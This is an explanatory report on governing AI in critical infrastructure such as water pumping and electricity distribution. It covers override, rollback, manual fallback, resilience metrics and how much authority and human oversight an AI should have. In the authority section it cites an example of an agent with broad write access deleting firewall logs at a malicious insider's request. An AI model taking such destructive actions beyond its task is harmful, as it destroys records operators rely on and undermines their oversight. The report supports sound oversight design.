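# Keeping AI systems governable in critical infrastructure: rollback, monitoring and oversight weighed against resilience benefits

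## Critical infrastructure, resilience and what it means to keep AI governable

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. Electricity, water, transport and communications are the standard examples, but governments differ on which others to include. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) counts eleven sectors in the European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities, including banking, space and food. The sectors also depend on one another. A power cut stops water pumps and phone masts, and the phone outage then slows the crews restoring power.

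Critical infrastructure policy first focused on protection, which meant preventing disruptions. As Sharma and Pursiainen describe, attention has since shifted towards resilience, which is the ability of a service to withstand disturbances, keep its essential functions and recover. Many arguments for AI in infrastructure are about resilience. For example, a model can flag a transformer that is about to fail, or work out a faster way to reconnect customers after a storm. But AI can also cause disturbances, and these count towards resilience too. A tool that prevents ten short outages a year but causes one long one may well leave the service worse off.

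CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in a workshop report that critical infrastructure operators have used AI for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, for example to spot malicious activity on their networks. Generative models and agents (software that takes actions in response to a prompt) are newer, and CSET found that many operators lack the expertise to run them. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system in its own operations, here usually the utility or network operator rather than the company that built the model.

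### Where the AI sits

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment. While an office system failure might leave staff without email, an OT failure can cause a tank to overflow or a circuit breaker to fail to open.

Engineers commonly describe operational technology (OT) with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from sensors and motors at the bottom to business software at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* places AI uses on that stack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

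| Purdue level | What is there | An AI use in the guidance | Illustration: a water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Device data trains models or reveals significant deviations | Pressure sensor, pump motor |
| 1, local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | A lightweight pre-trained model detects local anomalies | The box that starts and stops a pump |
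| 2, local supervisory | Control-room systems and screens for one process | A model finds early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators | The screen for one pumping station |
| 3, site-wide supervisory | Systems for a whole site, including archives of past readings | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance | Years of vibration records for every pump |
| 4 and 5, enterprise | Business IT | Agents and language models streamline business processes | Scheduling of repair crews |

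Predictive models typically operate at levels 0 to 3, while large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, typically operate at the business levels. CISA and its partners write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

A system's level is only a rough guide to the harm it can do. An LLM at level 4 that drafts a new pumping schedule has no direct connection to the pumps, but that offers little protection if the operator on duty pastes the schedule into the control screen without reading it.

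### Where the word "governable" comes from

The term "governable", as applied to AI, goes back to US military policy. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended five principles for military AI, the last of which was that systems should be governable. In the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the board asked for systems that could detect and prevent unintended damage, and for a way to achieve "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of any system in use that began to misbehave. In a footnote, it worried that requiring a complete off switch could constrain the Department of Defense, since some existing non-AI systems can't be turned off or recalled after a certain point.

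The U.S. Department of Defense revised this principle before adopting the full set in February 2020. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* requires the ability to "detect and avoid unintended consequences" and "the ability to disengage or deactivate ...". The final text drops the phrase "human or automated", so it doesn't specify who or what should shut a system down. This matters in practice on a power network, where a protective relay can act in a fraction of a second, faster than an operator can.

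NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). Its "governability" principle is close to the Pentagon's wording but adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". In it, disengagement and deactivation are examples of the steps people might take, whereas the Pentagon named only those two.

Both texts concern armed forces, and neither binds a water company. The American principles bind even the Pentagon only loosely. Pentagon officials developed the early principles into six tenets, set out in a 2021 memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, asked about the tenets in a survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different AI weapon or tool. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously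 monitor their project after deployment.

Standards engineers use a different word, controllability. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines it as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, such as a separate piece of software. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions so that its state changes. A system that can no longer receive or execute instructions is in an "out of control state", which a broken communications link is enough to cause.

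ISO/IEC calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight". "Prerequisite" is accurate because controllability is a property of the machine and its interface, so a system can be fully controllable even when nobody is on shift in the control room. For an infrastructure operator, governability is the ability of responsible people to notice what an AI system is doing, intervene, and run the service safely without it. It therefore also depends on the staff, their training, the spare equipment and the contract with the vendor.

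The vocabulary is still changing. President Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 requires AI systems to be "steerable and controllable", according to the summary in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). On the civilian side, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST, the US standards institute, would write a risk-management profile for AI in critical infrastructure. The first task it lists for the profile is to harmonise definitions between the AI and infrastructure fields.

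### Four abilities, and how a pumping station can lack one

For practical purposes governability comes apart into four abilities: to notice, to intervene, to revert and to continue without the AI.

Noticing means that a person, or an alarm that does not rely on the AI, detects the problem within the time to harm, which is the interval between a wrong action or missed event and the point when nobody can prevent the damage. That interval may be under a second on a power line and most of a day at a large reservoir. Some problems develop too gradually to stand out on any single day. In model drift, for example, a model loses accuracy as operating conditions move away from its training data.

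A person intervenes by using an override, which overrules or stops an AI action. The override should leave the equipment in a safe state, meaning one in which it can remain without causing harm. Many plants also have safety functions, which are protective actions, such as tripping a breaker, that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. An operator should want these functions to work whether or not the AI is working.

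Reverting, or rollback, means returning to an earlier state known to be good. That state can be a model version, a configuration, or the control arrangement the station had before the AI took over a task. Continuing means running the service without the AI, using conventional automation or manual operation as the fallback.

The Pentagon and NATO principles and ISO/IEC's two conditions cover noticing problems and intervening, but not returning to an earlier version or keeping a service running in the meantime. Soldiers may accept a malfunctioning system simply stopping, but a town's water supply has to keep running. Guidance from CISA and its partners, written for infrastructure, covers all four. It advises operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, write contracts that give the operator control over disabling AI features, maintain a known good state so that staff can tell when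 to restore from a backup, and make sure AI-enabled processes can revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

A hypothetical pumping station shows how an operator can have one of these abilities without the others. The station fills a hilltop tank that holds about eight hours' supply for the town below. For years, a simple rule started the pumps when the tank fell to 40% full and stopped them at 90%. The utility then installs an AI controller that forecasts demand and pumps when electricity is cheap.

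Suppose the controller misjudges a heatwave and lets the tank run low. An operator sees the level falling and presses the stop button, which works as the vendor promised. The AI releases the pumps, and they stop. But the utility removed the old 40/90 rule during the upgrade, and the two people who knew how to sequence the valves by hand have retired. The utility can notice the problem and intervene, but it can't run the pumps without the AI, so the override has turned a poor pumping schedule into an approaching loss of supply. Stopping the pumps is safe for the equipment, but it can be bad for the service and dangerous for a hospital on the same main.

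Other combinations fail differently:

- The operator sees the tank falling, but the controller runs in the vendor's cloud, the link is down, and the station has no local switch. She can notice and can't intervene.
- Last month's model version sits ready to load in ten minutes. The tank's level sensor has fouled and reads high, though, and the low-level alarm uses the same sensor. The utility could revert, but nobody knows there is anything to revert from. Loading the old version wouldn't help much anyway, since it would read the same bad sensor.
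- The crew can run the pumps by hand for a week. The vendor's last update overwrote the earlier configuration and nobody kept a copy, so hand operation goes on for as long as the vendor takes to find the bug, and the crew gets tired.

Gaps like these can also develop after a system is installed. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A utility that could run its pumps by hand when it installed the controller may have unintentionally lost that ability three years later.

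Testing the AI alone will not reveal most of this. A deployer can run the new controller in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its outputs control nothing. This can show a good deal about the controller's forecasts, but nothing about whether the night shift can take back control of the pumps. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It therefore needs evidence about people and equipment as well as the model.

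### The comparison that matters

A decision about AI in infrastructure concerns one function at one service, such as pump scheduling at a single station. The operator has to judge whether the service would be better off with the AI than under each of three alternatives. The AI should be assessed together with the means to notice problems, intervene, revert and keep the service running, and with what those means cost. The comparison must count disruptions from all causes, including the AI.

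| Option | At the pumping station | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with governability | New controller, separate level alarm, local switch, stored versions, the old rule kept ready, drilled crews | Better scheduling, with a limit on how long an AI fault lasts | Money, staff time, and some speed where checks hold the AI back |
| AI without governability | New controller only | Better scheduling at the lowest price | A fault may last until the vendor fixes it |
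| Non-AI automation | The old rule plus a timer for cheap electricity | Part of the gain, with behaviour that staff can read off a page | Fixed rules miss conditions nobody wrote down |
| No change | The old rule | No new cost and no new way to fail | Existing waste and outages go on |

Comparing an AI system that has governability safeguards with one that lacks them shows what the safeguards are worth, and comparing it with non-AI automation, such as a timer, shows what the AI adds. A business case that compares the new AI only with current operations doesn't separate the two effects, and it credits the AI with every improvement a cheaper device could have delivered.

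CISA and its partners tell operators to check first whether an established capability would meet the need. Their worked example shows how easily this step can be skipped. It describes a fictional plan to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, with success metrics that include 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but gives no figure for what an ordinary vibration alarm would achieve on the same generator.

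An operator can end up with AI it cannot govern, without intending to, by buying the controller this year and putting off the alarm, the drills and the spare copy until next year. Small operators are at greater risk, since CSET found that differences in resources between providers strongly affect how well they can manage AI risks. For a utility with six staff, the realistic choice may be between a timer and no change. Light safeguards are reasonable for some uses, such as a maintenance model that can read data but control nothing. Sharma and Pursiainen accordingly match the degree of human oversight to the task.

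The fallback is hard to account for because it is both a cost of the AI and a source of resilience. Crews who can run the pumps by hand are a cost of the AI because a careful operator would not deploy the controller without them. The same crews also keep the town supplied when a storm cuts the station's communications or an intruder locks the control system, events unrelated to the AI. Before the AI arrived, operators maintained part of this skill by starting pumps every week. Once a controller does that for them, the utility has to pay for drills to keep them in practice.

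Counting only the differences between options avoids this problem. If, for example, keeping the crews ready costs 100,000 euros a year with the AI in place, and the utility would have spent 70,000 euros on them anyway because of storms, the AI's share is 30,000 euros. Charging the AI the full 100,000 would overstate its cost, and crediting it with the water that the crews deliver during a storm would overstate its benefit. But if the utility let its manual skills lapse years ago and restores them only because of the AI project, then measured against the present, the whole 100,000 is a cost of the project and the extra protection in storms is a benefit. The comparison then also needs a variant of "no change" in which the utility trains the crews but doesn't buy the AI.

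## Measuring what the AI adds to resilience

To compare AI with simpler automation or with no change, an operator needs a figure for each option in the same unit. Locating faults with 99% accuracy means little to customers unless their power comes back sooner. A more useful claim would be that, on normal days, the AI cuts each customer's interruptions by six minutes a year more than rule-based switching would. The operator can check that figure after a year, and its finance department can put a price on it.

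### Minutes, energy and bad days

Electricity distributors count customer-minutes interrupted. A fault that cuts off 1,000 customers for 90 minutes adds 90,000 to the total. *Asset-Normalized Distribution Reliability Budget Optimization Using Historical Outage Benefits and Work-Type Learning* (2026) sets out the usual indices, which come from an IEEE standard. The System Average Interruption Duration Index (SAIDI) is the year's customer-minutes interrupted divided by the number of customers served. SAIFI, the frequency index, is the number of interruptions per customer. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives CAIDI, the average length of an interruption for the customers who had one.

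Customer-minutes count a flat and a steelworks equally, while energy not supplied weights each customer by the electricity they would have used during the interruption. Suppose 1,000 homes drawing 1 kilowatt each lose power for two hours, while a factory drawing 5,000 kilowatts loses it for half an hour. The homes account for 120,000 customer-minutes and the factory for 30, but the factory has more energy not supplied, at 2,500 kilowatt-hours compared with 2,000 for the homes. Energy not supplied has to be estimated, since no meter records what people would have used. Neither measure distinguishes customers such as hospitals, so an operator that supplies them should list them separately.

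Storms can dominate either measure, so the IEEE standard sets a threshold for "major event days", exp(α + 2.5β), where α and β are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of daily SAIDI. It excludes days above the threshold from the normal statistics. If the average customer loses power for 0.2 minutes on a typical day and β is 1, the threshold is about 2.4 minutes. When the logarithms follow a bell curve, roughly two days a year exceed it.

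Leaving those days out makes ordinary performance easier to follow but hides the days when resilience matters most. Duke Energy Florida reported an average of about 64 minutes of interruption per customer in 2025, excluding named storms, its lowest in more than two decades. Florida's regulator wants both versions, so Duke Energy Florida's *Annual Distribution Service Reliability Report* gives results before and after adjusting for extreme weather and other events.

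The benefit of a new tool should also be measured separately for normal days and major storms. Duke has installed switches that detect a fault and reroute power around it, and Duke Energy Florida (2026) credits them with avoiding more than 300,000 hours of customer outages in a year. According to figures in the trade magazine T&D World, the same technology avoided 3.3 million hours during Hurricane Milton. Averaged over the company's 2 million customers, that is about 9 minutes each in the ordinary year and 99 minutes in the storm. If a storm like Milton came once in ten years, normal days and storms would contribute about equally to the long-run average.

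An operator should still keep the normal-day and storm figures separate. The normal-day figure is based on many small faults, while the storm figure is based on a few events that may not resemble the next one. RAND, the American research organisation, also warns that an AI could make erratic decisions in a natural disaster that its training data represent poorly. A tool that helps every week could then do harm in a rare disaster, and a combined average would hide this.

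### The rival may be a simpler machine

Duke doesn't mention AI when it describes its switches. The switches are a form of fault location, isolation and service restoration (FLISR), which *Survey on Methods for Detection, Classification and Location of Faults* (2025) compares with manual handling. When a tree falls on a line, a breaker opens and everyone beyond it loses power. Sensors along the line register which sections the fault current passed through. The system opens the switches on either side of the damaged section, then reconnects the healthy sections, from a neighbouring line if necessary. Only the customers on the damaged section have to wait for a crew, and the crew has less line to search.

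A program can do all this with fixed rules. Duke says its system can cut the number of customers an outage affects by as much as 75% and can often restore power in under a minute. These are the company's own figures, and the "hours avoided" depend on its estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Even so, they make fixed rules a strong baseline for an AI to improve on. An AI that restores supply in 40 seconds where rules take 55 adds almost nothing that a customer would notice. Its benefit has to come from the faults that rules handle badly, for example when rooftop solar has changed the flows on the line or when the obvious neighbouring line is already near its limit.

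The same question comes up when AI is used to shift electricity demand. *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with households in three programmes that asked them to use less electricity at peak times: one was fully automated, one gave people an app, and one left everything to them. Automated households cut their consumption five times as much as those in the other two programmes, and the app, which still required effort, made no difference. Only the timing of the peak events was randomised, so part of the gap between programmes may reflect who signed up for which. Still, much of the gain seems to come from sparing households the effort, which a plain timer can also do.

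### What the generator target leaves out

CISA's fictional generator plan targets 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness, a measure of how productively a machine runs. The plan lacks a baseline, and the only risk that CISA and its partners list is that staff replace equipment too early. They don't list the opposite error, in which the model misses a failing part and the generator stops without warning.

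A generator could meet the downtime target while its service gets worse. Suppose it is out of action for 100 hours a year, 80 for planned maintenance and 20 for breakdowns. The AI advises fewer inspections, planned downtime falls to 50 hours, and breakdown time rises to 25. Total downtime is now 75 hours, 25% less, and maintenance costs have probably fallen too. But operators schedule maintenance for quiet periods, when other plant can cover, while the five extra hours of breakdowns could come at any time.

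The target also doesn't account for how the generator's downtime affects anyone's electricity supply. If the machine is one of six and the other five can carry the load, 25 fewer hours of downtime may save money without preventing any interruptions. If it is the only backup at a hospital, one missed failure matters more than all the planned downtime. A better target would limit unplanned outages and missed failures, include an estimate of the energy not supplied as a result, and compare both with what a vibration alarm and a fixed inspection schedule would achieve.

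### RAND's cold week

Where field data are scarce, researchers model the benefit. In *The use of AI for improving energy security*, van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) used PyPSA, a power-system model, to estimate how several AI applications would affect energy security. RAND's own account of the work describes a simulated week of severe cold in Europe, when the grid struggled to keep homes warm.

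| AI application | What it does | Result in the modelled week |
|---|---|---|
| Load reduction | Adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings to use less energy | Reserves more than doubled; average costs fell by around 10% |
| Load shifting | Moves demand to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine | Little effect on prices; better reserves and fewer sharp swings in demand |
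| Wind-farm control | Operates turbines automatically | Almost no savings |

Load reduction looks impressive here, and the result is plausible, since energy that buildings don't use on the coldest evening doesn't have to be supplied. The wind result is less conclusive than it looks. Van Soest and colleagues found no evidence that AI on the grid's side of the customer's meter was effective, but they say their approach may be the reason. They also found that combining applications would not necessarily improve energy security in every respect, so an operator shouldn't add up the gains from separate products.

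Reserves are spare supply for when demand jumps or a power station fails. Doubling them prevents an interruption only if the grid would otherwise have run short, and most interruptions have a more local cause. An item from the vendor Sense in the trade magazine POWER cites a US government figure that more than 90% of American outages occur on the distribution grid. Extra reserves can't restore power to a street when a tree has brought down its line. The 10% saving needs a baseline too, because a fixed rule that turned down every office thermostat by a degree on cold evenings would also have reduced demand.

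One week also can't represent several years of weather. *Preparing for the worst* (2025), which uses a European version of the same model, separates short-term from long-term resilience and gives each its own metrics and stress tests. It finds that backup capacity is needed but that its finances are precarious because the weather varies so much from year to year. AI that shifts demand by a few hours can help on a cold evening, but it can't replace backup capacity in a bad winter.

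### When many operators have the same advantage

A benefit that one operator measures may shrink as others adopt AI too. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, explores this with a game-theory model of a grid. The players are generators, which pay to produce power, and load aggregators, which earn money by supplying it to consumers. At each step, one randomly selected player changes how much it produces or takes, usually choosing the option with the best payoff but occasionally a poor one. Every payoff includes a heavy penalty when total production and consumption don't match.

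The researchers scored the whole grid by adding up the aggregators' benefits, then subtracting the generators' costs and the mismatch penalty. The best runs ended near zero, and worse ones had large negative scores. They then gave some players an AI advantage, testing four kinds separately:

- a full range of options, where players without AI could only move a little from their current position
- more frequent turns
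- half the risk of losing communications
- a stronger tendency to pick the best option

For each kind, the study ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps at several levels of adoption, mostly ranging from one AI-enabled generator and one AI-enabled aggregator to twelve of each.

Scores declined only when the full range of options was available. With three AI-enabled players of each type, the grid scored about −16,000 on average and stayed fairly stable. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs diverged and fell towards −4.5 million. This happens because a player with every option open occasionally makes a very large wrong move, and players who can only take small steps can't make up for it.

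The model does not include the confusion described in RAND's popular account of the paper, in which operators without AI struggle to understand the others' unexpected moves. If anything, the players without AI held the grid steady, because their mistakes were small. In the original version of the game, every player has the full range of options. When Tapia and colleagues ran that version, many simulations fell to the same low level and none recovered. The result is therefore more about the size of the moves than about AI as such. In this model, a grid run by people free to make sudden large changes would behave the same way.

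When the researchers restricted AI-enabled players to small steps as well, the score settled near −970,000, far better than −4.5 million but well short of the −16,000 that a few unrestricted players achieved. If real grids worked like this, limiting an AI's moves would reduce performance somewhat but avoid a collapse.

It is an open question whether they do. The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, it covers only one decision algorithm, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier study it is based on. The scores also can't be converted into minutes of interruption. The finding applies mainly to generators and large traders whose choices affect one another through the shared balance of supply and demand. It applies less to a distributor switching its own local lines, though two distributors whose AI systems rely on the same spare capacity might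 have a smaller version of the problem.

### Results from real lines

AI could most plausibly save customer-minutes during restoration. *Understanding the limits of snapshot-based fault diagnosis in distribution networks* (2026) explains that how long customers go without supply depends largely on how quickly someone finds and isolates the fault. The usual method calculates the distance to the fault from voltages and currents at the substation. On a line with many branches, several places can lie at that distance, and a crew may have to drive to each.

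The best recent field evidence comes from a California study, *Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* (2026), by Cody Warner, a project scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Calderon. It examines Gridscopes, sensors that monitor the condition of power lines, on Pacific Gas & Electric's network. The study uses data from 2022 to 2025 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change on lines that received sensors with the change over the same period on lines that did not. This avoids crediting the sensors with the effects of a mild year, for example.

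Gridware, which makes the sensors and was a partner in the research, reports that outages became 16% shorter in the median protection zone (a stretch of line that one protective device can cut off). In areas with frequent outages, the average reduction per customer was 24%. The sensors were also associated with 48% fewer fires started by power lines during periods when the utility had set its breakers to trip at the slightest sign of a fault. Gridware gives a benefit-cost ratio of 3.3 for the sensors combined with operating measures like these breaker settings, and 13.4 for adding the sensors where such measures are already in place.

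These results come from several years on working lines, which is more than most products have. But Gridware's announcement doesn't call the product AI, so the study is better evidence for faster fault-finding than for any particular method. The 16% is also a change in CAIDI, the average length of an interruption for customers who have one, and CAIDI can be misleading. If two faults each cut off 1,000 customers, one for 30 minutes and one for 120, the average interruption lasts 75 minutes. If automation prevents the 30-minute outage, customers lose fewer minutes in total, but the average rises to 120. A 16% fall in CAIDI means a 16% fall in SAIDI only if the number of interruptions stays the same.

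Laboratory results look much better. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) lists one system that identified the type and zone of a fault with over 99% accuracy on a simulated test network. Another identified the faulty line at least 99.5% of the time in simulation and every time in laboratory tests. Such accuracy is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee a much shorter outage. If a crew takes 50 minutes to arrive and an hour to replace a pole, a model that identifies the right pole in three milliseconds saves only the time the crew would have spent searching.

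Estimates of how much outage time is spent locating the fault vary, even within a single article. T&D World's *Next-Gen Fault Location*, a promotional article about a product from the company EGM, puts the share at two-thirds and later at "over 50%". If the share is half, the AI must cut search time by 30% to shorten outages by 15%. If it is two-thirds, a cut of 22.5% is enough. EGM tested its product with real equipment connected to a simulated grid, which is a stricter test than software alone but doesn't show how the product would perform on a rural line in winter.

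Other recent announcements give less to measure. Sense claims "proven value" from pilots of fault detection inside smart meters but gives no figure for outages. *Hydro-Québec Takes a Zone-by-Zone Approach to Cutting Distribution Outages* (Larson, 2026) reports that the utility aims to cut distribution outages by 35% by 2033 with AI and LiDAR, a laser-scanning technique. Even if the utility meets this target, the total alone won't show how much of the reduction came from AI and how much from the scanning. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI research projects, several of them on grid operations. According to POWER, nearly all the awards are first-phase efforts to find out whether an approach works. In the same coverage, a scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory said AI could run studies for connecting data centres up to a thousand times faster. That would help planners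 a good deal, but it doesn't yet show any effect on interruptions.

Many utilities may be unable to produce better evidence. According to T&D World, the consultancy Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 American utilities in April 2026. All of the utilities were testing or using traditional, non-generative AI, but only 3% had fully integrated their resilience planning and had a company-wide strategy for measuring its value.

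### A distributor works out its benefit

A fictional electricity distributor has 500,000 customers, who each lose supply for an average of 120 minutes a year, or 1 million customer-hours in total. All figures in this example are illustrative. A vendor offers an AI restoration system that would cut the total by 15%, compared with 10% for rule-based automation. The distributor puts the cost of each lost customer-hour at $20.

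| Option | Minutes lost per customer | Customer-hours lost | Customer-hours saved | Value of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 1,000,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Rule-based automation | 108 | 900,000 | 100,000 | $2.0 million |
| AI restoration | 102 | 850,000 | 150,000 | $3.0 million |

The AI's extra gain is 50,000 customer-hours a year, or six minutes per customer. This is 5% of the original total and is worth $1.0 million. The vendor would probably advertise $3.0 million, but the distributor could get $2.0 million of that without any AI.

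This smaller figure is also more sensitive to the AI's actual performance. If the AI cuts interruptions by 12% instead of 15%, its benefit over no change falls by a fifth, from $3.0 million to $2.4 million, but its benefit over the rules falls by 60%, from $1.0 million to $400,000. At 10%, the AI adds nothing over the rules. A distributor that wants to rely on the $1.0 million therefore needs good evidence about both systems, ideally from the same lines in the same months. It can't substitute the Californian result of 16% for the vendor's 15%, even though the numbers are close, because the Californian result is for a different index and a different product. Running the AI in shadow mode would show whether it finds faults sooner than the rules do, but not whether customers get their power back sooner.

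The $20 is also an average, and it may be far too low for a cold store or a clinic. The distributor should apply its figures only to normal days and make a separate estimate for storms, without assuming that the 15% still holds when half the sensors have lost their communications. The $1.0 million doesn't subtract the extra cost of the AI and its safeguards, or the cost of any outages the AI causes.

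## Deciding how much authority the AI may have

The extra six minutes the distributor hopes to save each customer depend partly on what it lets the AI do. If the restoration system may operate switches by itself, many customers can have their power back in under a minute. They wait longer if a control-room operator must approve the switching first, but the operator then has a chance to stop a mistake. The same software can run either way, so its capabilities don't determine how much authority it should have.

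In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for deciding how much authority an AI system may have at ExxonMobil, where they work. A reviewer first rates the system's technical capability on a five-level scale, and the rating sets a ceiling on its authority. The reviewer then lowers the allowed level, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable. At the lowest level, the AI runs only when a person calls it, and a project that is still too risky goes back for redesign. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) had already treated autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, with levels named after the user's role, from operator to observer. Zheng and colleagues add a check on what a mistake would do in the real world.

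ExxonMobil holds two systems one level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the job alone, but a supervisor approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues give no incident rates for either system, so the examples show that a company can apply the procedure, but not that the procedure prevents accidents.

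### Four questions for each function

The restoration system reads sensors, proposes a switching plan, opens switches and closes switches. Each function may deserve a different level of authority, so a single decision for the whole system is too broad. For each function, the distributor needs to know what the AI can change, how bad its worst credible action is, how quickly harm would follow, and whether anyone can undo the effect.

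Reviewers should answer the first question from the system's permissions, since its job description may be narrower. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an agent with broad write access for installing security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it deletes them. Reviewers should also assess the assembled system. Each component of ExxonMobil's data tool rated a level lower on its own than the components did together.

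The worst credible action is the most harmful thing the AI could do with the permissions it has been given after a plausible failure, such as a stuck sensor, an out-of-date network map or an intruder. For switching on feeders, the lines that carry power from a substation to customers, it is probably closing a switch that energizes a line someone is touching. The AI's average accuracy at switching is of little use in judging how harmful its worst action could be.

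Speed needs two answers, because harm can follow from a missed event as well as from a wrong action. Asking a person for approval is workable only if

time to alert someone + time to decide + time to act < time to harm from a missed event.

Letting the AI act while a person supervises is workable only if

time to notice a mistake + time to decide + time to reverse it < time to harm from a wrong action.

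The AI's authority should depend on whether a person has time to review an action beforehand and whether the action can be corrected afterwards. With a full hilltop tank holding eight hours' supply, both conditions are easily met. If there is no time for review but the action can be corrected, the AI has to act at once, and a supervisor can correct it later. If there is time for review but the action can't be corrected, a person should approve it beforehand. If neither condition is met, nobody can intervene at the time, and safety depends on limits that engineers built in earlier.

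It can also be hard to tell whether an effect is reversible. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent's saved changes, which a programmer can reverse, with commands to a chemical process, which may be impossible to reverse. They class repairs by ExxonMobil's data tool as reversible but warn that an unsupervised repair could silently lower data quality. Someone has to notice such an error before reversing it. On a power line, a switch can reopen in seconds, but reopening it doesn't undo a shock that someone has already received.

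### Four modes of oversight

Sharma and Pursiainen offer four modes for dividing the work between people and AI.

| Mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation; the AI acts within preset safety limits and has a fallback | Routine operation, and stabilisation too fast for people |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
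| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action before it happens | Restoring service and reconfiguring a network |
| Human in command | Set goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

An operator can combine these modes or switch between them. "Human in command" almost requires this, because the term specifies who sets the rules but not who approves each action. On ExxonMobil's scale, an AI that acts within policies set by people is at the highest level of autonomy, which Zheng and colleagues nickname "mind off". Sharma and Pursiainen recommend nearly the same arrangement for the situations where they most want human judgement. A procedure that puts a "human in command" of a crisis should therefore state whether that person approves each action or only wrote the rules.

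### Four tasks

The table applies the four questions to four tasks on an electricity network. The answers are illustrative, and an operator would have to work out its own for its equipment.

| Task | Worst credible action | Time to catch a mistake | Can staff undo it? | Suitable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance advice | Rates a failing transformer as healthy | Days to months | Yes, until it fails | AI recommends, staff decide |
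| Feeder switching after a fault | Energises a line that someone is touching | None | The switching, but not the injury | Automatic under set conditions, otherwise approval |
| Millisecond stabilisation | Pushes voltage the wrong way, so generators disconnect | None | Rarely in time | Automatic within fixed limits |
| Load shedding in a crisis | Cuts off a hospital, or sheds too little to save the grid | Seconds to hours | The supply, but not every consequence | People set the order and limits, and approve cuts when there is time |

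Sharma and Pursiainen place predictive maintenance under human-on-the-loop supervision, which fits an AI that books repair work itself while a manager watches. If the AI only reads data and staff decide on every job, a person is already in the loop. The task's name is a poor guide to the risk, which depends on whether the AI can write to the work schedule. Even an AI that only gives advice can do harm if nobody checks the transformers it rates as healthy.

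Their criteria call for approval of feeder switching. Many American utilities were already using conventional automation to switch feeders without it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 switching operations at five utilities over one year. Automatic switching typically took less than a minute, while switching that an operator had to validate could take five minutes or more.

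| Compared with estimated outcomes without the technology | Automatic | Validated by an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in customers interrupted | About 55% | About 35% |
| Reduction in customer-minutes interrupted | About 53% | About 47% |

Requiring approval seems to reduce the benefit a lot in the first row but fairly little in the second. This is probably because the Department counts an interruption only if it lasts more than five minutes, so a short wait for approval can add a customer to the count but few minutes to the total. On these figures, utilities that required approval still achieved nearly nine-tenths of the reduction in customer-minutes. But the comparison is rough because the utilities had different networks. For example, CenterPoint required validation throughout, while Duke's system was fully automatic.

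The distributor can estimate its own cost of waiting for approval. If approval adds four minutes for 1,000 customers whom the system could otherwise reconnect immediately, the delay totals 4,000 customer-minutes, or about $1,300 at the illustrative $20 per customer-hour. That is a small amount to pay to avoid one serious injury, but a lot to pay at every fault if the operator's check rarely finds a problem.

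A compromise is to let the AI act alone only under certain conditions. The manual for Oracle's fault-restoration software describes an automatic mode in which the program carries out a switching plan only if it predicts no overload on the network. Otherwise, an operator has to review the plan. The distributor could add its own conditions, such as no crew on the line and no sign of a second fault. It might also let the AI open switches more freely than close them, since closing a switch puts voltage on a line. The distributor needs to check the conditions using information that doesn't come from the AI. If the AI uses the same outdated network map to plan the switching and to check for overloads, the error that makes the plan wrong may also hide the overload.

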